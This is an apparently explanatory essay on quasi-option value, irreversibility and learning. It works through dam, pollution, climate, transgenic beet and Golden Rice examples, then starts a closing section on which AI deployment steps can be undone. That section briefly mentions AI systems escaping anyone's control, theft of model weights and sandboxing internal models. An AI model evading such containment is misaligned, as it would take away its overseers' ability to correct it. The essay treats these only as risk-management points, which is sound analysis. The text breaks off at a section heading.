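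Sharing the risk reduces the risk premium but not the quasi-option value. If a hundred people with wealth of 20 each took a hundredth of the dam, their risk premiums would add up to only about 0.01. Mäler and Fisher derive the general result, which goes back to Arrow and Robert Lind. When a project's gains and losses are independent of people's other income, the total cost of bearing the risk shrinks towards zero as more people share it. The quasi-option value would still be 4 for the group, because a bad dam loses 8 however many people own it, and the fish study could still prevent that loss.

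Some risks can't shrink like this. Mäler and Fisher point out that each person enjoys or loses all of a public good such as an uncrowded wilderness, so the total cost of bearing that risk grows with the population. A government might therefore have good reason to be risk averse about losing a canyon, but this would be a separate reason to preserve it from the prospect of learning more about it.

### Why Weisbrod option value can have either sign

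Weisbrod option value reflects risk aversion. It is the most a person would commit to paying, whatever happens, to keep a resource such as a park available, minus the benefit they expect from using it. Whether it is positive depends on the circumstances in which the person would want to use the park. Many economists first assumed that it must be positive, because paying to keep a park available looks like buying insurance.

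Suppose someone with the same square-root satisfaction and wealth of 20 has an even chance of wanting to visit a park. A visit would be worth 4 to her, so her expected benefit is 2. If the park closes, she faces an even gamble between losing 4 and losing nothing. She would pay about 2.06 to avoid that gamble, so her option value is +0.06.

Now suppose that her income is uncertain too. She will have either 30 or 10, and she will want the park only if she has 30, because it is expensive to reach. Her expected benefit is still 2, but she would pay only about 1.47 to keep the park, so her option value is −0.53. She would pay less than her expected benefit because she owes the fee even if she turns out to be poor, when the money matters most to her and she gets nothing for it. Suppose instead that she would visit only when poor, because she could no longer afford to go abroad. She would then pay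 about 2.70, and her option value would be +0.70, because the park would insure her against a bad year.

Mäler and Fisher derive a general formula in which the option value depends on how much the person dislikes risk, how much the benefit varies, and how the benefit moves with income. They also combine this kind of option value with learning over time, and in that model it can't be negative. The person in that model pays today out of an income she already knows, which removes the uncertainty that produced the −0.53.

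### Common mistakes

People who confuse these quantities can reach the wrong decision even when each number is correct. One mistake is to count the benefit of learning twice. The 5 for waiting already includes it, so adding the quasi-option value to get 9 is wrong. If the first-period gain were 6, building now would be worth 7 and be the right choice, but an official who compared 7 with 9 would wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, say that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit when the analyst has already allowed for learning. Mäler and Fisher similarly say that a subsidy equal to the value of the coming information would correct the choice of a decision-maker who ignored that information, but distort the choice of one who had already counted it.

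The Dixit–Pindyck value causes a similar problem. Adding it to the value of the better choice between building now and never building gives the value of the whole opportunity, which for the original dam is 2 + 3 = 5. But an analyst may instead add it to a net present value that already allows the project to start later. For the dam with the early loss, that net present value is 1, from building in the second period without news. Adding the Dixit–Pindyck value of 4.5 gives 5.5, although the opportunity is worth only 5, because both figures include the 0.5 gained by postponing.

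Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper to correct a different error. Myrick Freeman, another environmental economist, had claimed in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative even when information arrives independently of development. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had instead calculated the net advantage of waiting over building now, which can be negative. For the dam with a first-period gain of 5, that net advantage is −1.

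Some writers use "quasi-option value" to mean something else. *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (2016), a cost-benefit study of the particle accelerator near Geneva, cites Arrow and Fisher for a quasi-option value related to "any future, but unpredictable economic benefit of new knowledge". Such benefits may well matter, though the study describes this one as very uncertain. But they come from building the collider and making discoveries with it, whereas Arrow and Fisher's value comes from learning before taking an irreversible step. Confusing the two could lead a reader to count the benefits of building the collider as a reason to delay it.

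A preference for flexibility doesn't by itself create quasi-option value either. A government might leave a river undammed so that its successors can decide for themselves. That could be a good reason, but it concerns who should decide. Leaving the river undammed has quasi-option value only if the successors will know more than the present government and might choose differently because of it.

The result doesn't support a general precautionary principle, though some people read it that way. Stronger forms of that principle require regulators to block anything that might do serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an action's being irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". The dam with a first-period gain of 5, for example, should be built even though it is irreversible. If no study could ever reveal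 the danger, opponents of a dam would have to argue instead that the expected losses are too large or that nobody should take such a risk.

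## When does the prospect of learning justify more caution, and when less?

The dam example offers only two choices, to build or to wait. The 1974 result holds for choices of this kind, so expecting to learn more can turn a decision to build into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. Governments also have to decide how many hectares to clear or how much carbon dioxide to allow. The irreversibility effect is the claim that expecting to learn more should make today's irreversible commitment smaller. It can fail for decisions about amounts, because the prospect of learning is sometimes a reason to go further today.

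Epstein proved the all-or-nothing case in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). Building now is worth the same whatever a later study finds, while waiting is worth at least as much with a better study as with a worse one. So a government that would wait for the worse study would also wait for the better one. In the dam example, waiting is better once the detection probability passes 0.25, and improving the study can't reverse that.

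### What counts as better information

Epstein's proof uses the statistician David Blackwell's definition of a "better" study. One source is more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever her options and payoffs, does at least as well with the first as with the second. Blackwell showed that this holds exactly when the worse source can be produced by adding noise to the better one. For example, randomly reversing the verdict of a perfect report on the river one time in five produces the fish study that is right four times in five.

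A more informative source also spreads beliefs further apart. The perfect report moves the chance of the good case to 0 or 100 percent, while the fish study moves it only to 20 or 80 percent.

Blackwell's definition leaves many sources unranked. For example, it ranks the fish study neither above nor below a study that raises no false alarms but catches only a quarter of bad rivers. With the dam's usual payoffs, waiting for the fish study is worth 3.2 and waiting for the other study only 2. If the good case were worth +30, waiting for the other study would be worth more, 12 against 11.2, because the fish study's false alarms would block a much more valuable dam. Because neither study is more informative, we can't use the theorems below to tell which should make a government more careful.

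### Epstein's condition

For choices of degree, let x₁ be the size of today's commitment and x₂ the later choice, made after some news about the unknown θ. Write π for the beliefs that the news leaves behind. The best the planner can then expect is

J(x₁, π) = max E[U(x₁, x₂, θ)]

where U is the total payoff, the average uses the beliefs π, and the planner picks the best x₂ that x₁ still allows. Epstein's condition concerns the marginal effect of today's choice, ∂J/∂x₁, which is how much J changes when x₁ rises slightly. If this is concave in π, a more informative source makes the best x₁ smaller or leaves it alone. If it is convex in π, a more informative source makes the best x₁ larger or leaves it alone. If it is neither, some improvements in information raise x₁ and others lower it.

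Better information spreads out later beliefs without changing their average. By Jensen's inequality, this lowers the expected value of committing a little more today if that value is a concave function of those beliefs, and raises it if the function is convex.

Suppose the government can build any share x of the dam now and the rest later. Building x now brings a first-period gain of 8x − 4x², so the first parts built are worth the most. In the second period, the whole dam is worth either +10 or −8, and a share of it is worth that fraction of the total. Let p be the chance of the good case after the news. If p is above 4/9, the government will finish the dam, so having built slightly more today makes no difference to later value. If p is lower, it stops, and each unit of dam already built is worth 18p − 8. The marginal effect of building more now on later value is therefore the smaller of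 0 and 18p − 8. The smaller of two straight lines is always concave, so learning should lead to caution here.

Without news, p stays at one half, the marginal effect is 0, and the government builds the whole dam at once. If the fish study is coming, the effect will be either 0 or −4.4, with an average of −2.2. The government then builds until the marginal first-period gain, 8 − 8x, falls to 2.2, at 72.5 percent of the dam. If a perfect report is coming, it builds half the dam.

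Epstein's own example was a planner who paves farmland for highways. He found the same pattern whenever the payoffs in the two periods add up and the only link between the periods is that paving can't be undone. In a discussion paper, Mäler (2002) calls this a fairly general proposition. But it excludes cases where today's actions directly change later gains or losses, as pollution usually does.

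### Pollution that accumulates

Suppose a mine can release metal into the reservoir behind the dam in each of two periods. Releasing an amount r brings a benefit of 12r − r²/2 in that period. The metal stays in the water permanently, and at the end it does damage equal to θ/2 times the square of the total released, where θ is equally likely to be 0 (harmless) or 2 (harmful).

If the regulator will learn nothing, the best plan is to allow a release of 4 in each period. If it will learn θ before the second period, it should allow 6 in the first, then 12 in the second if the metal is harmless and nothing if the metal is harmful. The prospect of learning raises the early release by half, even though the release is irreversible.

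This happens because later restraint can make up for early releases. Once the mine has released 6, one more unit would do 9 of damage on average if no news were coming. With news coming, it would cost only 6, because the regulator can stop later releases in exactly the case where the metal is harmful. (The early limit is still only half of the 12 that the mine would choose if it ignored the damage.)

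Irreversibility still favours caution in this example, but not strongly enough to decide the matter. Suppose the harmful case is rarer and worse, with θ equal to 4 and a probability of one in four, so that the average damage is unchanged. After bad news, the regulator would now want to remove metal. If it could, at a cost given by the same formula, it should allow an early release of 8. Since it can't, it should allow 6, which is still more than the 4 it would allow if it expected no news.

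Global warming has the same structure, because carbon dioxide accumulates and the damage is uncertain. Ulph and Ulph's *Global Warming, Irreversibility And Learning* (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. The mine example shows how this can happen. The marginal effect of early releases is convex in beliefs as long as the mine would still release something later, but it is concave at the point where the regulator would rather remove metal than add it.

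Ulph and Ulph derived their own sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect. They then added learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical climate model. For most parameter values in that model, governments should cut emissions less today if they expect better information about the damage than if they expect none. This contradicted what many economists and climate advisers had concluded from Arrow, Fisher and Henry.

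The answer also depends on the curves the modeller chooses for benefits and damages. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) solved the Ulphs' model in general and confirmed that learning raises early emissions when both curves are quadratic, as they are for the mine. Learning has no effect on early emissions with certain logarithmic curves, and lowers them with certain square-root curves.

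### Prudence and risk aversion

The planners so far have cared only about average outcomes, but Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked what happens when society dislikes risk. In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage grows with total consumption. Scientists report on the toxicity before the second period.

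The prospect of better science has two opposing effects. People expect to choose better later and so to be better off, which gives them less reason to hold back now. But their later consumption will also vary with the findings, and some people save more when their future consumption is more variable.

Two properties of the utility function v, which measures satisfaction from consumption, determine which effect is larger. Absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′, the rate at which an extra unit of consumption loses its value as consumption grows. Absolute prudence is −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly a person saves against future risk. Gollier and colleagues found that better science reduces early consumption only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. This condition is also sufficient if the risk is small, if it has only two possible outcomes, or if v belongs to a family that includes the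 power and logarithmic functions. For any v outside that family, better science lowers early consumption in some cases and raises it in others.

With constant relative risk aversion, a single number γ describes a person's attitude to risk at every level of consumption c. Risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so prudence is at least twice risk aversion only if γ is 1 or less. Someone with γ = 1 is indifferent to an even chance of doubling or halving her consumption, and anyone with a higher γ would refuse that gamble. So in this model, leaving aside any effect of irreversibility, better science justifies consuming less today only if society would take the gamble.

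Gollier and colleagues worked through three values of γ, with and without a rule that people can't remove the toxic stock.

| γ | Prudence ÷ risk aversion | Effect of better science on early consumption | The same, if the stock can't be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | Falls | Falls further |
| 1 | 2 | None | Falls once the science is good enough |
| 2 | 1.5 | Rises | Falls or rises, depending on how much people learn |

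With γ = 0.5, the prospect of findings that would move the odds from even to 70–30 reduces early consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if nobody can remove the stock. Estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, and explaining the high historical returns on shares would take a value of about 30. If γ is that high, this model is a poor basis for precaution. Gollier and colleagues also suggest that several well-known climate models found little effect of learning because they used logarithmic utility, for which the effect is zero unless irreversibility matters.

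Epstein had already found the same threshold in a problem about saving. Although spending wealth is irreversible, people who will soon know more about investment returns spend less now only if γ is below 1.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than most economists recognise. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, another version of the work, accepts that the effect fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. With the utility functions in the table, that unwillingness is the same as a high γ.

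### Whether the news is worth more to someone who held back

De Lara and Gilotte (2009), in *Precautionary Effect and Variations of the Value of Information*, offer a condition that is easier to apply than Epstein's. It depends on how much the coming news would be worth at each given level of commitment today. If that value falls as the commitment grows, the prospect of news should make the commitment smaller. De Lara (2009) explains in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* that a planner who expects news maximises the same total as one who doesn't, plus the value of the news, so she favours commitments that make the news more valuable.

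The two examples give opposite results on this test. A perfect report on the river is worth 4 to a government that has built nothing, 2 to one that has built half the dam, and nothing to one that has finished it. A perfect report on the metal is worth 12 if the mine has released nothing and 27 if it has released 6, because a regulator with a contaminated reservoir has more to gain from knowing whether to stop.

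Having more options does not necessarily make information more valuable. De Lara (2025), in *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, gives the example of a diner choosing a starter at an unknown restaurant. Giving her the option of a dessert instead of the starter may make a restaurant guide more or less useful to her, whereas letting her have a dessert as well always makes the guide at least as useful.

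De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that every possible source of information is worth at least as much in one decision as in another only if the first decision amounts to the second plus a separate one, with the payoffs added. The dam built in shares meets this condition. A government that has built half still has to decide about the other half, while one that has built nothing faces that same decision plus a separate one about the first half.

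Salanié and Treich looked for every payoff function for which better information always moves today's choice in the same direction. They found a narrow class, which includes all payoffs that are linear in the unknown, and concluded that "ambiguity is the rule". In the cases they could settle, learning favours choices that increase the loss from later mistakes, because a better-informed planner will make fewer of them. This explanation runs counter to the usual emphasis on flexibility. It applies at the mine, where early releases increase the loss from misjudging the metal.

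They also found that the classic effect depends on treating irreversibility as absolute. Suppose the government could later enlarge or shrink the dam at a cost proportional to the square of the change. The fish study would then have no effect on how much it should build today, because after any given finding it would add or remove the same amount whatever the dam's original size (provided the dam never reached zero or full size). With other gradual costs, the prospect of the study could justify building either more or less today.

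### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these results assume that the planner can put a probability on each outcome. For a new technology she may know only a range of probabilities, which economists call ambiguity. They often model dislike of ambiguity by ranking each option by its lowest expected value across that range.

Suppose the government knows only that the chance of a good dam is between 40 and 60 percent. At 40 percent, building now is worth 0.2 and waiting for a perfect report is worth 4, compared with 2 and 5 at a known chance of 50 percent. The advantage of waiting grows from 3 to 3.8, but the value of the opportunity falls from 5 to 4. Ordinary risk raises the opportunity's value instead. If the outcomes spread to +14 and −12 at even odds, that value rises from 5 to 7, and the advantage of waiting grows from 3 to 5. Nishimura and Ozaki (2007) found that a firm's opportunity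 to make an irreversible investment likewise gains value with more risk and loses value with more ambiguity about the odds.

Ambiguity can also favour building at once if it concerns the study instead of the river. Suppose the odds are even again and the study's detection probability could be anything from 10 to 90 percent. At 50 percent, waiting is worth 3, more than the 2 from building, so the government should wait. At 10 percent, waiting is worth only 1.4, so a government that assumes the worst about the study has less reason to wait.

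In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich list aversion to ambiguity as a possible reason for precaution, separate from irreversibility and prudence. Elsewhere they conclude that the advice to keep more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has a "weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh the one that Arrow, Fisher and Henry found.

### What to check before citing the result

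Suppose a regulator halves the number of licences for a new pesticide because trial results are due next year, and cites the irreversibility effect. This is a choice of degree, so the 1974 result doesn't settle whether the cut is justified. That depends on whether the trial results would be more useful after a small release or a large one. If the pesticide builds up in the soil and farmers could stop spraying after bad news, the results may be more useful after a large release, and the prospect of getting them would then be a reason to issue more licences now.

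The regulator should also check that the argument depends on the prospect of learning, which is different from claiming that the less we know, the more careful we should be. Epstein compared the effect of starting out less uncertain with that of resolving the same uncertainty sooner, and found no general relation between them. If the case rests on a simulation, someone should rerun it with different benefit and damage curves, since choosing a quadratic or a square root can reverse the answer. The regulator also needs to know that restricting licences has no sunk costs of its own, and that the results will arrive even if few farmers use the product.

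Even when the effect holds, it gives only the direction of the adjustment, not its size. It can't justify halving the licences without an estimate of how much the trial will reveal. For the dam built in shares, the fish study justified holding back about a quarter of the project, and only a perfect report justified holding back half.

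## What if waiting also closes off options?

In the dam example, a government that waits gives up 1 and can still build afterwards. Delay can cause larger losses, which are of three kinds that are easy to confuse.

Waiting may delay a benefit. The dam starts producing power in the second period instead of the first, which accounts for the loss of 1. Waiting may also let a harm continue. Suppose the region burns coal while it waits, and the smoke does damage worth 2 in the first period. Waiting for a perfect report is then worth 3 instead of 5, which is still better than the 2 from building now. The chance to build may also disappear, because another buyer takes the site or a city upstream takes the water. This permanent loss of an option through waiting is called foreclosure.

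Late benefits and continuing harms each reduce the value of waiting by a fixed amount, so an analyst can add them to the first-period gain from building now. But when waiting could foreclose the option to build later, the whole project is at risk.

### The chance that the option survives

Let s be the probability that the government can still build after the wait. Waiting for a perfect report is worth 5 if the site is still available and nothing if it isn't, so on average it is worth 5s. Building now is worth 2. Waiting is therefore better only if s is greater than 0.4.

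That bar is harder to clear than it sounds, because small yearly risks add up. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate for losing the site is 9 percent a year, it has only a 39 percent chance of surviving a ten-year wait, and the government should build now. If the report took five years, the chance would be 62 percent and waiting would be better.

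At s = 0, the government must build now or never, so waiting is worth nothing and it should build whenever the expected total is above zero. The analyst who compared 2 with 0 at the start and recommended the dam would have been correct.

If the study is less accurate, waiting is worthwhile only when the risk of losing the site is lower. Waiting for the fish study that is right four times in five is worth 3.2 when the site is safe, so s, the chance that the site remains available, must exceed 0.625 for waiting to be better than building now. With a study that catches only a quarter of bad rivers, waiting is no better than building now even when the site is safe, so any risk of losing the site makes building now the better choice.

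Foreclosure also makes the size of the good outcome matter, contrary to Bernanke's bad news principle, because a government that waits may no longer get it. Using the earlier symbols (g for the first-period gain, G and L for the later gain and loss, and p for the chance of the good case), waiting for full information is better only if

1 − s < [(1 − p)L − g] / pG

The left side is the chance of foreclosure. The numerator is the advantage of waiting when the option is safe, which is 3 for the dam, and the denominator is what the government would lose if it lost the site. For the original dam, the limit is 3/5, or 60 percent. If the good case were worth +100, the limit would be 3/50, or 6 percent, so a 7 percent chance of losing the site would be enough to justify building at once. If the good case were worth +1,000, the limit would be 0.6 percent.

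The chance s that the site is still available matters only in the good case, because the government wouldn't build in the bad one. If other buyers want the site mainly when demand for power has grown, s in the good case may be much lower than the average. Similarly, a rival AI developer may be most eager to move first when the technology works.

### Paying to keep a choice open

The government may also be able to reserve the site while it waits. Suppose s is 0.3. Without a reservation, the government should build now, because building is worth 2 and waiting is worth only 1.5. But if it can reserve the site for 1, it can wait safely and expect 5 − 1 = 4. It should be willing to pay up to 3 for the reservation.

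Doing nothing can be the irreversible choice. Suppose the salmon are already declining and will die out before the study ends unless somebody builds a hatchery. The argument that favoured leaving the river undammed would then favour building the hatchery, because the hatchery would keep the salmon alive until the government has the results and can decide whether to protect them.

The number of options an action leaves open matters less than whether the government would ever use them. The right to build a second dam on a dry riverbed adds nothing, because no report would lead the government to use it. So it is more useful to compare what each action would let the government do after good news and after bad news, and how much better off it would be in each case.

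### Climate policy has two irreversibilities

Economists have had this argument at length over climate change. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions before the damage is certain. But most of the spending on those cuts is irreversible too, which is a reason to wait. If warming turns out to be mild, a power company can't recover the cost of its scrubbers.

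Pindyck, who co-wrote the book on investment, called these "sunk costs" and "sunk benefits". In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998, published in a journal in 2000), he modelled a pollutant that builds up and slowly decays. The damage per ton rises and falls at random, and the government can permanently end all emissions at any time, at a cost it can't recover.

In his main example, emissions are 300,000 tons a year and ending them costs $2 billion. The discount rate is 4 percent, the pollutant decays at 2 percent a year, and each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year. If the damage per ton were certain to stay constant, the government should act whenever it was above $16. If the damage per ton changes randomly by about 20 percent a year, the threshold doubles to $32, so the government should wait even though ordinary cost-benefit analysis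 favours acting.

A permanent pollutant does strengthen the case for acting sooner. Without any decay, Pindyck's formula gives thresholds of about $11 under certainty and $21 under uncertainty. But uncertainty still nearly doubles the threshold, and Pindyck found that more uncertainty always meant more delay. He explained that, in his model, adopting the policy commits society to permanently lower emissions, while waiting a month adds only a month's emissions.

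That asymmetry is partly an assumption. A government can repeal a carbon tax, and Pindyck acknowledged that treating every cost of the policy as sunk may be extreme. In his model, waiting also never resolves the uncertainty the way a conclusive report would, because the government sees the damage change but never learns what it will be later. A later note, *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, confirmed the solution used for these figures, in which damage is proportional to the stock of pollutant, but showed that his solution for damage that rises with the square of the stock was wrong.

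*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) combines the two forces in one model with learning. A government that expects to learn more may want to allow fewer emissions today, in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment is wasted. In Pindyck's summary of this work, learning lowers early emissions when control costs are recoverable, but can raise or lower them when some of those costs are sunk.

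Kolstad's companion paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), simulated economic growth and climate to see which force was larger. The build-up of greenhouse gases had no significant effect on the best policy today, while sunk abatement costs reduced investment. The build-up can have no effect because, as with the mine's metal, permanence matters only if bad news would make governments want to remove gases already in the air, not just emit less from then on.

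Kolstad also found that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one, because it could leave more flexibility. This resembles reserving the dam site, because the government acts against the danger without committing itself permanently.

Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, thought the earlier results depended partly on how the models defined irreversibility. In their model, society divides a fixed output each period between consumption and equipment for reducing greenhouse gases, and a catastrophe may strike at any time and destroy all future welfare. They compared a version in which the chance of catastrophe is constant with one in which it rises with the stock of gas, so that cutting emissions makes it less likely. In simulations with learning, treating the equipment as sunk lowered investment, while treating the gas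 as permanent raised it, and they judged the effect of the gas to be stronger. The case for investing early was stronger in the version where cutting emissions reduced the chance of catastrophe.

Five years later, the same two economists reached the opposite ranking. *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2003) used a two-period model with possible learning about damage between the periods. The two effects worked in the same directions as before, and a risk that depended on the stock of gas again raised investment. But the effect of sunk equipment was now much larger than either of the others.

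These models give good reason to expect both forces but little reason to say which is larger, because the answer changed with the definition of a permanent stock, the number of periods and the effects of a catastrophe. Even when sunk costs have the larger effect, that doesn't mean doing nothing is best. Kolstad, Narain and Fisher measured how irreversibility adjusts the best level of investment, and that level can still be high after a downward adjustment.

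### Transgenic sugar beet in Europe

In 1998 the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops, without formally banning them. One crop affected was a sugar beet that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. The beet might pass its genes to wild relatives or reduce biodiversity in the fields, and either change might be irreversible.

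Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2002), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, later published in a journal in 2004, asked whether the moratorium was justified for this crop. They had no estimate of the environmental harm, so they turned the calculation round and worked out how much irreversible harm Europe should be willing to tolerate. Their rule was

tolerable harm = irreversible benefits + (reversible benefits ÷ hurdle)

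The irreversible benefits come from using less pesticide and diesel. The reversible benefits are farmers' extra profits, which stop if they go back to ordinary beet. The hurdle, from Dixit and Pindyck's theory, is a number above 1 that grows with uncertainty about those profits. It ranged from 1.25 to 3.69 across member states and was generally higher in regions less suited to growing beet.

For the EU as a whole, the limit was €121 a year for each hectare planted with the new beet, or €103 million in total, which is about €1 per household. The moratorium was therefore correct if the average household would value the yearly harm at €1 or more. While it lasted, farmers gave up about €169 million a year. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, with no hurdle, harm of at least that amount would have been acceptable.

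People's actual valuation could be above or below the €1 threshold. Demont and colleagues doubted that households would accept the perceived loss of biodiversity for so little, which supports the moratorium. But *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* (2005), a later chapter on the same case, reports the same range of limits per hectare, €50 to €212, and treats a higher environmental cost as unlikely, which supports releasing the beet. Both views are compatible with the same calculation because the first is about households' fears, while the second is about what would happen in the fields.

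The estimates also rest on bold assumptions. Since no European farmer had adopted the beet, Demont and colleagues assumed that it would spread half as fast as a similar soybean had in the United States, and eventually cover 75 percent of the area. They estimated the uncertainty from farmers' profit margins between 1973 and 1995, before the technology existed. In their model, waiting is therefore worthwhile because of what it might reveal about profits. They treated the ecological harm as a known amount when deriving the rule, so the hurdle doesn't reflect what field trials might reveal about genes spreading to wild beet.

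The EU could lift the moratorium at almost any time, and the model assumes that the beet would still be available, so s is 1 and foreclosure doesn't affect the result. If seed companies had abandoned the crop after several years without a market, the delay would have cost more than the yearly €169 million.

### Golden Rice in India

The main harm from delaying Golden Rice was that children continued to suffer from vitamin A deficiency. Scientists had engineered the rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, cite estimates that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, more than half of whom die within a year of losing their sight. A prototype of the rice had existed since 1999, but India had not approved it.

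Wesseler and Zilberman used the delay to infer what the Indian government must have believed. In their model, the government knows the health benefits and the ordinary costs but fears a further irreversible cost. It will learn whether the fear was justified at an unknown future date. They assumed a 50 percent chance that the fear was unfounded, an expected wait of ten years and a discount rate of about 3 percent a year.

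Without the feared cost, introducing the rice in 2002 would have been worth $2.76 billion. Waiting for the answer was worth only $1.07 billion, because the benefits would start later and might never start. The government should therefore have delayed only if it put the feared cost at $1.7 billion or more, the difference between the two. Spread over ten years, this is $199 million a year. Wesseler and Zilberman described this figure as a measure of the opposition's economic power.

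The $199 million is the smallest feared cost that would explain the delay if the government behaved as the model assumes. It does not measure damage from the rice or money that opponents spent. The calculation would give the same figure if inertia or a badly run approval process had caused the delay. The figure is also sensitive to the assumed 50 percent chance that the fear is unfounded. With a 90 percent chance, the formula would give about $0.84 billion instead of $1.7 billion, and with a 10 percent chance it would give about $2.6 billion.

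They estimated the harm to people more directly, calculating that ten years of delay lost India 1.4 million years of healthy life, or 2 million without discounting. They used the pessimistic end of earlier forecasts for the rice's effect, and valued a year of healthy life at only $500 when converting to dollars. About three-quarters of the benefits were irreversible, mostly because they came from preventing child deaths.

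India's government could still approve the rice in 2012, but by then it was too late for a child who had gone blind in 2005. Whether a delay closes off options therefore depends on whose options one counts. The same distinction matters for people who might die while waiting for treatments that advanced AI could help discover.

The figure of 1.4 million holds only if the rice was ready in 2002. Critics, among them the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the journalist Tom Philpott, objected that it was not ready then and had still not reached the market more than a decade later. This is a serious objection, because if farmers could not have planted the rice until 2010, the wait for approval could account for only two of the ten years, or about 400,000 of the 2 million undiscounted life years.

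Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the 2002 date, and that regulation had contributed to the slow progress. Because each insertion of genes needed its own approval, breeders crossed a single version into local varieties one step at a time instead of testing many versions in parallel. This may well have slowed the work, but the 2014 calculation assumes a finished product waiting for permission, and offers no way to separate the years lost to regulation from those lost to ordinary breeding difficulties.

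The critics also objected that supplements and better diets could solve the problem without the rice. Wesseler and Zilberman agreed that cheap, effective alternatives would make the rice unnecessary, but pointed out that the deficiency remained common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa despite existing programmes. The benefits of the rice still have to be compared with what those programmes would have achieved in the same years.

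In the model, whatever the true date of the answer, the sooner the government expects it, the more weight it should give to an uncertain irreversible cost, because little is lost in a short wait. Each dollar of feared cost counts as $1.63 when the expected wait is ten years, and approaches $2 as the wait shrinks. Wesseler and Zilberman noticed that opponents can exploit this by raising a new concern whenever approval is near. Even if each short delay is reasonable on its own, a long series of them amounts to a ban. A regulator can guard against this by saying in advance which result it is waiting for and what it will do if the result doesn't arrive.

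### Irreversible harm on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) drew a general objection from such cases. He argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because every available step creates some risk, so the principle would forbid both regulating and doing nothing.

Sunstein still supported some precaution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. But he added that they must recognise when irreversible harms are "on all sides" of a problem, as they sometimes are. For example, a regulator who blocks Golden Rice to avoid an irreversible ecological loss may be accepting the irreversible loss of children's sight.

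Some defenders of precaution reply that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* uses the example of offshore oil drilling. If the alternative is nuclear power, both options carry risks to weigh. But if people could avoid the drilling by saving energy, the piece argues, drilling risks catastrophic and irreversible harm while saving energy carries "no appreciable risk."

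The reply is right that finding some irreversible harm on each side doesn't make the choice a tie. Suppose a dam would be worth +100 in the good case and −80 in the bad one, with the usual even odds and first-period gain of 1. Building now risks the loss of 80, while waiting risks missing the gain of 100 because the site might not survive. Building now is worth 11 and waiting for a perfect report is worth 50s, where s is the chance that the site survives, so waiting is better if s is more than 22 percent. If the bad case were only −8, s would have to exceed 94 percent.

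Sunstein's objection still applies to anyone who counts irreversible harms on only one side. Saving energy has downsides too, and an advocate who puts them at zero needs evidence, just as an advocate of drilling would need evidence that a spill is unlikely. A regulator with poor estimates of both should first look for a step like the site reservation or the temporary carbon tax, which costs something but leaves both choices available when better evidence arrives.

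## Which steps in deploying AI are irreversible?

Deploying an AI model can mean anything from letting a company's own staff use it to publishing it for anyone to download, and some of these steps are much easier to undo than others. In the dam example, the government should build at once if removing a bad dam would cost less than 2, and wait if it would cost more. Each step in deploying AI calls for the same comparison between the cost of undoing it and the gain from taking it early.

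A model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a developer can fully withdraw it only while nobody else has a copy.

| Step | What it involves | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the weights using many examples | Yes, by deleting them, though the money is gone |
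| Internal use | Staff run the model inside the company | Yes, but work the model did may remain |
| Hosted service | Customers send requests to a model on computers the company controls | Yes, often within days |
| Publishing the weights | Anyone can download and run the model | No |
| Spreading the methods | Other developers learn how to build such a model | No |
| Building institutions around it | Organisations redesign software and jobs to rely on the model | No, but the organisations can, over months or years |
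| Losing control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | No |

### Training and internal use

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer can't recover this money whether or not it releases the model, so it should ignore the cost when making that decision. Training doesn't commit the developer to a release, because it can still delete the weights or leave them unused.

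A trained model is worth stealing even before it is deployed. Thieves could remove its safeguards and use it without limits, and Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft. Still, if a company trains a dangerous model and waits to deploy it, a thief could steal the model and use it first.

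A company that uses a model only internally can stop at any time, but code the model has written stays in the company's systems. If the model later proves untrustworthy, staff have to find that code and check it. Running the model in a "sandbox", which limits its access to the internet and to files, makes its effects easier to contain. But some models are useful only if they can act outside a sandbox.

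### A service the company can withdraw

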